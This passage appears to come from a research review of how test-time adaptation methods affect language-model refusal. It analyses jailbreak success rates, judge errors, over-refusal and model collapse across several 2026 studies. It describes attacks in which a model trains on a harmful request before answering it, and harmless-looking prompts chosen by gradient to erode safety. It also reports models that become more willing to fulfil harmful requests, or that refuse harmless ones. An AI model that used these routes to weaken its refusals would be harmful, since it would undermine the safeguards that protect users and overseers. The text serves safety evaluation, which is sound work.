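Picking the worst step inflates the measured rate even when adaptation has changed nothing. If the true rate stays at 4% and four tests of 50 requests vary independently, the highest of the four will average about 7%. The rise after one step is larger than that, so picking the worst step does not explain all of it. For an operator who plans to take ten steps, the relevant row is the one for ten steps. The worst-step figure applies to an attacker who can choose the number of steps and knows which number works best on each model.

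The remedy is to choose the step in advance, or to find the worst step with half of the requests and report its score on the other half. In Kaplan's results, a preliminary run on a few questions suggested that harmful training had lowered one score by about 18 points, but a retest on newly written questions showed a drop of 12.

Comparing many update rules and measures makes it more likely that some differences will appear statistically significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models and corrected for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

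### Broken text that looks harmful

Most studies score replies with a judge, a second language model that reads each reply alongside the request and decides whether the reply is harmful. Feng, Qu and colleagues tested 13 judges on 200 replies that people had labelled, and agreement with the labels ranged from 67% to 96%. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 48 harmful replies and flagged no harmless ones, while Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety caught every harmful reply but also flagged 26 harmless ones. The choice of judge could therefore change a measured ASR by more than adaptation does.

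Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is nearly right. If the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, a true rate $a$ gives a measured rate of

$$s\,a + f(1-a),$$

and a true change of $\Delta a$ gives a measured change of $(s-f)\,\Delta a$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a rise of 10 points appears as 8.5. ASR@10 is more sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals, independently each time, a model that always refuses gets an ASR@10 of 18%.

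Adaptation can change the judge's error rate, because adapted models sometimes write broken text that the frozen model never produced. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such replies. Some introduced a list of drugs to make at home and then stopped, while others repeated one sentence about stalking or the word "malware" over and over. None contained harmful content, but their judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, scored all 50 as harmful. Many began with "Sure, here is", a phrase that the attack had trained the model to write.

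They added these texts to 300 genuine ones with human labels and tested three ways of screening out invalid replies:

| Validity check | Broken texts scored as harmful | Errors on the 300 genuine texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 27 | 78.0% |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 27 | 90.9% |
| Language model | 0 | 42 | 88.0% |
| Language model told about truncation | 0 | 27 | 92.3% |

On the genuine texts alone, the judge was 91% accurate. The fixed rules, which look for repetition, echoes of the prompt and a small vocabulary, missed five tidy-looking replies whose numbered steps contained only unfilled placeholders. The genuine texts stop after 150 tokens, and the plain language-model check classified some real harmful answers as broken because they ended mid-sentence. Telling the model about the cut-off solved this.

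The final accuracy of 92.3% is higher than 91% only because the test now includes 50 more texts that the judge gets right. The judge still made the same 27 mistakes on genuine texts, so it did not become better at recognising harm. How much broken text inflates a real ASR depends on how often the model writes it. If one reply in ten is broken and the judge flags all the broken replies as harmful, the ASR is 10 points too high.

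### Why a low ASR can be bad news

Antonelli and colleagues count invalid replies as safe, which is correct for measuring harm but makes a broken model look safe. In one of their attacks through a commercial fine-tuning service, the attack success rate fell from 17.8% after five steps to 0.2% after ten. The model may have begun to refuse again or stopped writing sensible answers. Reporting the shares of fulfilled, refused and broken replies separately would show which happened.

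A falling ASR can also mean that the model now refuses almost everything, so Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The harmless requests tested must resemble harmful ones, since few models refuse plainly harmless requests. XSTest has 250 suitable requests, including how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful counterparts that differ from them by only a few words, such as how to kill a person. Röttger and colleagues distinguish full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway.

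XSTest alone cannot detect a broken model, because it counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. Antonelli and colleagues' test of harmless requests has a similar gap. Its judge checks only whether the reply is a refusal, so gibberish would count as a non-refusal. A drop in over-refusal may therefore be another sign of damage.

An operator can check whether the model has broken down by measuring its accuracy on ordinary tasks and the diversity of its output. Diversity can be measured by counting the distinct opening sentences in replies to many different tasks. If refusal has improved, the ASR falls and the other measures stay about the same. If the model over-refuses, it also turns down more harmless requests. If it has broken down, accuracy falls steeply, and diversity often does too.

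None of the three main safety studies from 2026 reports all of these measures. Antonelli and colleagues check for broken text and test 100 harmless requests, but do not report task accuracy or diversity. Feng, Qu and colleagues have the most careful frozen control but report none of the extra measures. Khattar and colleagues report accuracy in mathematics but include no over-refusal test or validity check. They noticed a loss of diversity only when reading the training logs, where one model often gave the stock reply that a problem was "a classic" and its answer 0. In one of their runs on a small Llama model, the ASR fell from 18% to 0% while accuracy in mathematics fell from 6.2% to 1.2%, so the drop in ASR is weak evidence of better refusal.

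### Reading a results table

The numbers in this table are invented. An operator has tested a frozen model and four update rules, A to D, on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 200 ordinary tasks, with ten answers per prompt. The operator chose the number of updates in advance.

| Invented results | Frozen | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
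| ASR@10 | 15% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 28% |
| Broken replies to harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 8% | 8% | 35% | 3% | 7% |
| Ordinary tasks answered correctly | 70% | 71% | 64% | 12% | 72% |
| Distinct openings per 100 replies | 81 | 79 | 60 | 9 | 80 |

Rules A, B and C produce the same ASR, but only A improves the model's refusals. Rule B makes the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and some ordinary tasks. Rule C breaks the model, which gives broken replies and has an accuracy of 12%. An operator who didn't see those two results could mistake its low over-refusal rate for an advantage.

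Rule D is the easiest to approve by mistake because its ASR is the same as the frozen model's and its accuracy is the highest of all. But its ASR@10 has almost doubled. An attacker who tries each request ten times can now get an answer to 56 of the 200 harmful requests, up from 30. That is a rise of 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 19. Of the 200 requests, 31 that the frozen model refused all ten times now succeed at least once, while 5 changed in the other direction.

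## Testing refusal when the incoming text is ordinary

Most of the text a deployed assistant receives is harmless, and people who want something harmful often ask for it directly. In published tests, adapting on these ordinary inputs weakened refusal, strengthened it or left it unchanged, depending on the update rule, the text and the size of the update.

### Majority voting on mathematics problems

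Khattar and colleagues ran TTRL on five small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the models saw only problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Each run took 250 steps of eight problems, so each of the roughly 83 problems came up about 24 times. They sampled 64 answers per problem for the vote and trained a LoRA adapter on 32 answers, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

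They tested each model on three sets of jailbreak prompts before and after training. Two, JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak, are general collections. The third, called Llama artifacts, contains prompts that earlier researchers had tuned to jailbreak Llama 3 8B. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to identify harmful replies. The table shows the ASR before and after training, in per cent.

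| | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 24 | 40 → 34 | 70 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 21 | 36 → 38 | 76 → 77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 7 | 20 → 19 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 4 | 35 → 5 | 4 → 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 90 → 92 |

Only four of the 15 rates rose, none by more than 2 points. The training did change the models, since accuracy on the AMC problems rose in all five (from 24.0% to 37.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, for example). So TTRL on mathematics can improve mathematics and leave refusal roughly unchanged. This was true even where refusal was already very poor, as with Llama 3 8B, which fulfilled nine in ten of the prompts tuned against it both before and after training.

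The exception is the 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose ASR on WildJailbreak fell by 30 points. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 22.0% to 31.5%, so it had not lost its general ability to answer. Results on the other two sets cannot show whether its refusals grew stronger in general, because it already fulfilled only 4% or 5% of those prompts. Khattar and colleagues do not explain the drop, and they did not test whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

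Small changes in this table mean little, because the paper's rates before training are not always consistent. The experiments with harmful inputs use the same models and prompt sets, so their starting rates should match the ones here, but those for the 1-billion-parameter Llama don't. Its starting ASR is 20% on WildJailbreak and 0% on the Llama artifacts in one table, but 6% and 18% in another. Different subsets of the prompts might account for this, but a gap of 18 points without any training is larger than 14 of the 15 changes above. The starting rates on JailbreakV-28k agree to within 1 point throughout the paper.

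### Adding fifty harmless instructions

Khattar and colleagues then mixed 50 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of everyday instructions and questions, into the mathematics problems. They trained for 350 steps instead of 250 to keep the amount of mathematics about the same. They report the ASR only on JailbreakV-28k. All figures are in per cent.

| | ASR before | ASR after | AMC accuracy before | After mathematics only | After mathematics and instructions |
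|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 38 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 25 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 22 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 20 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The ASR rose in all five models. The rises of 2 and 3 points could easily be noise. The other three are less likely to be noise, particularly the increase from 4% to 20%, which would be about 3.6 standard errors even with only 100 test prompts.

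Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward made the models better at following instructions and that this carried over to harmful requests. This is doubtful because the vote compares only the last tokens. An answer to "Write a poem about autumn" earns a reward if it ends like the largest group of answers, regardless of how well it follows the instruction. Like harmful answers, poems and recipes often have endings that vary too much for a clear majority.

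Another difficulty is that GRPO gives no direct push towards compliance when all 32 training answers follow the instruction, as they usually would for a harmless one. Suppose that only one of them has the winning ending. That answer gets an advantage of +5.6 and the other 31 get −0.18 each, so the advantages add up to zero. The step makes one compliant answer more probable and the other 31 less probable.

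A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. If a model ends many of its answers with the same offer of further help, the vote would favour those answers, and the model might then take the same eager tone with harmful requests. General damage to the model could also explain the rise in ASR. The 3-billion-parameter Llama had the largest rise and ended up worse at mathematics than it started. But the smallest Qwen gained 11 points of ASR and kept nearly all its improvement in mathematics, so damage cannot be the only cause.

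Two further runs would help identify the cause. One would train on mathematics alone for 350 steps, to check for an effect of the extra 100 steps. The other would use the same 50 instructions with randomly chosen labels. If the ASR rose just as much, the content of the vote would not be the cause. The result matters to operators even without an explanation, because a real assistant gets far more everyday instructions than competition problems. The filter that withholds the reward when the winning label is not a number would skip most such instructions, but Khattar and colleagues tested it only with harmful prompts in the stream.

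### Adapting on the request itself

The incoming text can also be a harmful request written in plain language. Antonelli and colleagues tested a model that first trains on such a request using the input-perplexity rule, then answers it and discards the update. The user supplies no examples, special wording or target answer.

Their headline figure, a rise in average ASR@10 from 4% to 17%, uses the worst number of steps for each model. The results vary widely between models, all of which were trained with LoRA adapters. The figures are ASR@10 on 50 requests, in per cent.

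| | Frozen | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Four of the seven models account for almost the whole increase. Gemma never rose above its frozen rate, and the two largest models barely changed. In the other four, the effect appeared at some step counts and not at others. Llama 3 8B, for example, was unaffected after one step, much less safe after two and five, and back to its starting rate after ten.

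Part of the reason is probably that Antonelli and colleagues chose a separate learning rate and adapter setting for each number of steps, usually making the steps smaller when there were more of them. They had tuned these settings for a different attack, in which the model trains on the opening words of a harmful answer. They did no separate tuning for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Their published settings allow a rough comparison of how far each run could have moved the model. An adapter of rank $r$ enters the calculation with a multiplier, here $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, where $\alpha$ is a setting. Since the optimiser moves each trained weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, a rough ceiling on the change after $k$ steps is proportional to

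$$k\,\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

For Llama 3 8B this comes to 0.0006 for one step, 0.0036 for two, 0.0080 for five and 0.0017 for ten. Of these four runs, refusal weakened only in the two with the highest ceilings. Across all 28 adapted runs in the table, the 14 with the highest ceilings raised ASR@10 by an average of 11 points, while the other 14 lowered it by an average of 1 point. On JailbreakBench, a second set with 100 requests, the same two groups raised it by an average of 15 points and 1 point respectively.

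This measure is crude and does not explain every result. For Qwen3 8B, five steps had a higher ceiling than two but did no more harm. The lower half also contains every run of Gemma and of the two large models, so some of the difference may be due to the models. The measure still casts doubt on the idea that size protects a model, because the large models received small updates. Those updates were large enough to matter, since training on five harmful examples with the same settings broke both large models.

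Results on a third set of requests, about weapons and illegal drugs, are more worrying. A single step raised Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 from 19% to 85%, but it was zero after five or ten steps. Qwen3 32B, which had looked unaffected, rose from 10% to 25% (from 5 to 12 of the 48 requests). When Antonelli and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter, one step raised its ASR@10 from 6% to 75%.

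The self-supervised update had no such effect when run through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. The ASR@10 of both Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was zero after five and ten steps. Local runs of Qwen3 8B gave a similar 2% at those step counts. Training on harmful examples through the same service worked well on both models, so the zero scores do not show that the service is safer.

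Refusals of harmless requests mostly fell too. On harmless counterparts of the JailbreakBench requests, the average refusal rate across the seven models dropped from 14.6% to 9.7% after two steps, and Llama 3 8B accounted for more than half of the drop. That model seems to have become more likely to answer in general, though broken replies would also count as non-refusals in this test.

### Harmless text in a continuing chat

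Feng and colleagues used persistent updates with almost the same rule, taking one step on each user message. Their main experiment is an attack, but two controls isolate the effect of harmless text. In both, the model answers eleven increasingly harmful messages, but after each one it trains on a harmless text instead of on the message. This text is either a harmless query on the same topic or an unrelated instruction from Alpaca, a public training set, and it never enters the conversation. The model then answers a final harmful request. The table gives ASR@10 over 100 such conversations, in per cent.

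| | Frozen control | Trained on harmless text, same topic | Trained on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 66 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 14 | 28 |

The changes range from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 10, and average almost exactly zero. Neither kind of text consistently made the models more or less safe. Same-topic text made Llama less safe and Gemma safer, while unrelated instructions had no effect on Llama and made Gemma less safe. With 100 conversations and eight comparisons, a few gaps of about 10 points could arise by chance. The texts may also have a real effect on particular models, but only repeated runs with other harmless texts could distinguish that from chance.

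By the rough formula above, the ceiling on the size of these updates after eleven steps is 0.035, almost three times the highest ceiling in Antonelli and colleagues' tests. The comparison is imperfect because steps on eleven different texts can partly cancel out. Still, it suggests that a large update on harmless text does not consistently weaken refusal.

Two other kinds of conversation gave similar results. In one, the first four messages ask for harmless analogies, and training on them changed ASR@10 by −16 to +4 points. In the other, the early messages are innocent-looking questions about a person connected with the harmful topic. Training on those changed no rate by more than 2.5 points.

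In all these tests, the conversation was an attempt to wear the model down, even when the training text was harmless. The closest test to normal use is a set of 400 sessions in which Qwen3 8B adapted to the opening messages of real conversations from WildChat, a public archive of chats. Feng and colleagues ran these sessions to test an alarm and did not end them with a harmful request, so there is no refusal rate. The alarm goes off when a fixed set of 100 harmful answers becomes clearly more predictable to the model. At least one update triggered it in 81% of the sessions, but the change over a whole session stayed below a slightly lower threshold in all 400. Ordinary messages thus often make harmful answers more likely for a moment, but the effect does not seem to build up. This is only mildly reassuring, because the change over a whole session also failed to trigger the alarm when an attack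 succeeded.

### Harmless prompts that are not neutral

Some harmless text can have a large effect, even if typical harmless text has little. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a related way of training a model on its own output. One copy of the model sees a prompt with an added cue, such as the word "Excellent", and a second copy, which sees the prompt without the cue, learns to give the same token probabilities. The next round uses the updated model for both copies. In preliminary trials with randomly generated harmless prompts, this training did not make the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

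They then searched for harmless prompts that would. For a set of $n$ harmful requests $q_i$, they took an unsafe answer $y_i^+$ from a copy of the model that had already lost its safety behaviour and a safe answer $y_i^-$ from the original. The model's preference for the unsafe answers is

$$J(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\log p_W(y_i^+ \mid q_i)}{|y_i^+|} - \frac{\log p_W(y_i^- \mid q_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right],$$

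where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Each harmless prompt gets the score $\langle \Delta W, \nabla_W J\rangle$, where $\Delta W$ is the update that the prompt would cause. A high score means that the update points towards unsafe answers. It is the same inner product that decides whether any small update strengthens or weakens a refusal.

Training only on the highest-scoring prompts raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 14B fulfilled from 31% to 53%. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the share rose from 26% to 70%. In a variant where the cued copy writes the training answers, the share reached 83% for Qwen3 14B and 70% for Phi-4. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the training epoch with the highest combined score on two safety tests.

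Users do not normally choose their messages by computing gradients, so random prompts are the better guide to ordinary traffic. But the experiment shows that an operator cannot assume an update is safe just because a person reading the text would find nothing wrong with it.

### Safety scores over longer self-training

The clearest steady decline comes from outside test-time adaptation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after a training method called Absolute Zero. The model invents coding problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check both. The method involves no users or human-written problems.

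On three general safety tests, every model gave fewer safe replies after training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, safe replies fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 points. Shao and colleagues gave requests for malicious code only to the two models specialised in programming. Refusal fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger one. They also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually throughout.

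Unlike TTRL, Absolute Zero gets its reward from running code, so wrong majority votes cannot have caused this result. Refusal can evidently erode even when the training signal is accurate and, as Shao and colleagues note, the self-generated data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

It is less clear how much trained refusal the models had to begin with. All four started as base models, which have only been pre-trained, so their "safe" replies may often have been poor attempts at an answer rather than refusals. Training that made them more capable could then lower the safety score without making them less inclined to refuse. The programming models' loss of refusals is harder to explain this way, though rewarding working code also gives a model an unusually direct incentive to write code whenever asked.

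Khattar and colleagues' mathematics runs were longer, at 250 steps, and showed no such decline. Those runs started from chat models and trained only an adapter. They also repeated the same 83 or so problems, whereas Absolute Zero keeps producing new tasks. A study by He and colleagues found a similar difference for reasoning, where training was stable on a few repeated problems but unstable on many. If refusal behaves similarly, an assistant that keeps learning from new questions for weeks could drift more than the short tests suggest, but none of these studies tested this.

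### What to expect from each update rule

For TTRL, the subject matter of the stream appears to determine whether refusal changes. An operator who restricts updates to problems with short, comparable answers can expect refusal to stay about the same, at least over a few hundred steps. Including open-ended instructions in the vote is a bad idea until someone explains the rises in Khattar and colleagues' second experiment.

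Input-perplexity learning on harmless messages changes refusal unpredictably, but the average change is very small. Training on a plainly worded harmful request before answering it is more dangerous, because it can weaken the model's refusal of that request within one or two steps. Smaller updates reduce this risk in most of the tests. Updating only after the answer prevents the update from affecting that answer, but a persistent update would still affect later turns.

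These studies report no refusal results for the certainty rewards. Their accuracy in mathematics does not measure safety, so an operator who prefers one of them would have to run the whole comparison, including a frozen control. The comparison would also be needed for current commercial models, since nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

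## Testing refusal when harmful requests are among the inputs

TTRL applies its voting step to harmful requests as well as ordinary ones. Khattar and colleagues tested the effect by mixing jailbreak prompts into mathematics problems. Most of the models became more likely to refuse such prompts, but all of them did worse at mathematics than after training on the problems alone.

### Three harmful requests in every eight prompts

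These runs used the same five models and update rule as the mathematics runs. Khattar and colleagues added 60% as many jailbreak prompts as there were problems, so a batch of eight prompts contained, on average, five problems and three jailbreak prompts. Each run used one of the three jailbreak collections, and they measured the ASR on other prompts from the same collection. The table shows the ASR before and after training, in per cent, with the ASR after training on mathematics alone in brackets.

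| | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 5 (24) | 41 → 3 (34) | 74 → 0 (67) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 10 (21) | 36 → 2 (38) | 82 → 94 (77) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 2 (7) | 6 → 1 (19) | 18 → 0 (0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 1 (4) | 35 → 16 (5) | 8 → 0 (6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 (1) | 3 → 0 (4) | 90 → 88 (92) |

The ASR fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Four of the falls were 5 points or less and could be noise, but the other nine ranged from 7 to 74 points.

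The figures in brackets are a better baseline than the untrained model, because they separate the effect of the harmful prompts from that of the mathematics. With harmful prompts in the stream, the ASR was lower than the bracketed figure in 11 cases, equal in two and higher in two. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 16% with harmful prompts in the stream, but it fell to 5% with mathematics alone.

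The test prompts were not in the stream, so the change must have spread from the requests the model trained on to similar ones. But prompts from one collection often resemble each other in style, so these results don't show whether a model that learned to refuse one kind of jailbreak would also refuse another.

### Does voting amplify the dominant behaviour?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do with the added prompts, whether that is refusing or complying.

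In 12 of the 15 cases, the model complied with fewer than half of the requests at the start. The ASR then fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1% in the other. This is what the claim predicts, but it is also what would happen if the vote favoured refusal regardless of the model's earlier behaviour. Only the three cases in which the model mostly complied can separate the two explanations:

- The smallest Qwen went from 74% to 0%, the opposite of what the claim predicts.
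- The larger Qwen went from 82% to 94%, as predicted.
- The largest Llama went from 90% to 88%, which is practically no change.

One success in three is weak support, and the size of that success is a little uncertain because Khattar and colleagues give the larger Qwen's starting rate on these prompts as 76%, 78% and 82% in different places. In a shorter version of the paper from January 2026, they call the effect on harmful behaviour "weak".

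The claim fits the results better if "dominant" means the most common label rather than the most common kind of behaviour, because the vote picks the most frequent label, however small its share. Suppose that refusals are spread evenly over the requests and that half of them end in the same word, and so share a label. Out of 64 answers, the smallest Qwen would give about 17 refusals, with eight or nine sharing a label. The larger Qwen would give about 12, with six sharing a label, and the largest Llama about six, with three sharing one. Four harmful answers with the same label would then outvote the Llama's refusals, but it would take nine or ten to outvote the smallest Qwen's. This would explain why only the smallest Qwen switched to refusing, though three cases from three different models are too few to confirm it.

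The assumption that refusals are spread evenly across requests also matters. If a model always complied with some requests, the votes on those requests would contain no refusals to reward, and any improvement on them would have to come from training on other requests.

### Why refusals can win with a minority of votes

Khattar and colleagues say the strong shift towards refusal occurs because refusals have stock endings, such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot comply", which harmful answers lack. They don't count how often these endings occur.

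Other studies offer indirect support. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the wording of refusals, reports that 77% of those from Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason. A refusal without a reason is short and has little room to vary. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that the share of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals beginning with a stock phrase fell from about 76% to 51% when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, rose from 1.0 to 2.0. Khattar and colleagues sampled at 0.6, which should make refusals more uniform. But the vote counts only how a response ends, and refusals that begin with a stock phrase may still end differently.

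This advantage might be smaller in models that explain their refusals, because the reasons differ from one request to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Punctuation also matters, because if the software counted a full stop as the last token, most refusals and most harmful answers would get the same label.

Khattar and colleagues' other extractor returns a number or an empty string, which removes the influence of similar endings. They used it to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen with six proportions of JailbreakV-28k prompts, from 5% to 60%. The ASR fell further as the proportion rose, so refusal can grow stronger even when the last word doesn't matter.

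A likely reason is that harmful instructions often contain numbered steps, while refusals rarely contain numbers. For example, if 17 of 64 answers refuse and 30 of the 47 that comply include numbers, the empty label wins with 34 votes, from the 17 refusals and the 17 harmful answers without numbers. If the model trains on all 64, each answer with the empty label gets an advantage of +0.94 and each of the others gets −1.06. The advantages add up to +16 for the refusals and −16 for the harmful answers, even though only about a quarter of the answers were refusals.

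The same extractor would give no such push if the harmful answers were all in plain prose, because every answer would then have the same label and reward. This may be why Khattar and colleagues did not see the stronger effect in every model and with every attack. With either extractor, the reward for a refusal depends on how it ends or whether it lacks a number, not on whether it is the right response to a dangerous request.

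### The loss in mathematics

Khattar and colleagues call the accompanying drop in mathematical accuracy a "reasoning tax". They measured it against normal TTRL, which trains on the problems alone. The figures are percentage accuracy on the AMC problems.

| | Untrained | Normal TTRL | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
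| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Accuracy was between 1.5 and 14 points lower than after normal TTRL. The losses for the largest Llama may be overstated, because another table in the paper lists its accuracy after normal TTRL as 11.0%, not 14.0%. The two Qwen models always finished above their untrained accuracy, so they lost only part of the benefit of TTRL. The Llama models finished below their untrained accuracy in eight of nine runs, though in three of those the difference was 0.3 points or less.

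Part of the loss may come from training on fewer problems. The mixed runs had 350 steps, like those with harmless instructions, but only five problems in each batch instead of eight, so the models still trained on about an eighth fewer problems than in normal TTRL. That can explain a smaller gain, but not an accuracy of zero.

The rewards on harmful prompts appear to have caused both the fall in ASR and the loss in mathematics. Both disappeared in a further run, in which Khattar and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen on the same kind of mixed stream but gave no reward when the winning label was not a number.

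In the training logs, the largest Llama often began its solutions with "Therefore, which means that the", whatever the problem. The smallest Llama, trained with WildJailbreak prompts, gave the stock reply that a problem was "a classic" with the answer 0. Its final accuracy of 1.2% is what a model would score by giving the same answer to all of the roughly 83 problems and getting one right.

This kind of failure can occur without harmful prompts. Ding notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) that prolonged training on majority votes can leave a model giving the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that voting drives a model towards one answer for all inputs because the problems share the same weights.

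Ding works this out in a simple model with two possible answers. The logit of one answer to prompt $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that prompt alone, $v$ is common to all prompts and $\lambda$ sets how strongly they share it. The common part could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With $N$ prompts and a learning rate of $\eta$, the average change per update is

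$$\Delta z_i = \eta\left[\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle\right], \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p$ is the probability for the logit $z$, and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all prompts. This form of $F$ applies to a vote among three samples. Each prompt's own push is divided by $N$ because training reaches that prompt only once in every $N$ prompts, while every prompt contributes to the common push.

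When different problems favour different answers, their contributions to $\langle F \rangle$ largely cancel. Contributions from harmful requests would not cancel if the requests all drew similar refusals. Suppose that $z$ is the logit of a stock reply, with three harmful requests at $+1$ and five mathematics problems at $-3$. The model gives the stock reply to the requests 73% of the time and to the problems 5% of the time. Each request contributes $+0.091$ and each problem $-0.041$, so the average is about $+0.009$. The average is positive even though there are more problems than requests, because the model is so confident about the problems that each contributes little. With about 133 prompts in the stream, the shared effect outweighs a problem's own negative contribution once $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.2, and the stock reply becomes more likely even for mathematics.

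Ding tested the theory in simulations and in a small transformer, where removing the common part prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again. Neither test involved refusals. But the theory could explain why a small mixed stream could cause damage even though He and colleagues found that training on 128 mathematics problems was stable. Their problems had different answers, whereas the harmful requests may all have pushed the model in the same direction.

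### Safer judgement or partial collapse?

The lower ASR could reflect better judgement or a model that gives stock replies to everything. The evidence differs between the two model families.

Collapse is a plausible explanation for the smallest Llama, whose accuracy in mathematics fell to 1.2% in two of its three runs. It is a less plausible explanation for the Qwen models. The larger one's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 36% to 2%, but it solved 32.3% of the mathematics problems, up from 24.0% before training, so it was clearly still giving sensible answers.

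Across the 15 runs, large gains in refusal did not coincide with large losses in mathematics. The biggest fall in ASR, from 74% to 0%, came with the smallest loss in accuracy, 1.5 points. The largest Llama model lost the most accuracy and could no longer solve any of the problems, yet its ASR hardly changed and was still 88% on the artifacts. Damaging a model's reasoning evidently doesn't make its answers to harmful requests safe, or at least doesn't make the judge score them as safe.

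The earlier runs with 50 harmless instructions reduced mathematical accuracy by an average of 5 points compared with normal TTRL, similar to the 7 points with harmful prompts, but the ASR rose in all five models. If lost ability were the main cause of the lower ASR with harmful prompts, the harmless instructions should have lowered it too. The type of prompt in the vote therefore seems to affect refusal more than the loss of mathematical accuracy does.

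This still doesn't show that the smallest Qwen became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may have learned to recognise the style of the Llama artifacts and refuse anything written that way. Ruling this out would require testing harmless requests in the same style, which Khattar and colleagues did not do.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Instincts* that a self-generated reward can strengthen refusal without a comparable loss of ability. They trained four chat models on about 15,000 unlabelled safety prompts, using the token-entropy reward, which favours confident answers. Before training, refusals had lower average entropy than harmful answers in every model (0.48 versus 1.16 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example).

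The entropy ranges of refusals and harmful answers overlap, however. If both follow normal distributions with equal spread, the reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen refusal would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful answer in only 66% to 76% of cases. Although the reward is higher for refusals on average, it would therefore be higher for the harmful answer in the other 24% to 34% of cases. The next table shows the percentages of jailbreak attempts that failed and of mathematics problems answered correctly, before and after training.

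| | Failed jailbreaks | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3 → 99.1 | 16.8 → 20.5 | 49.0 → 51.2 |
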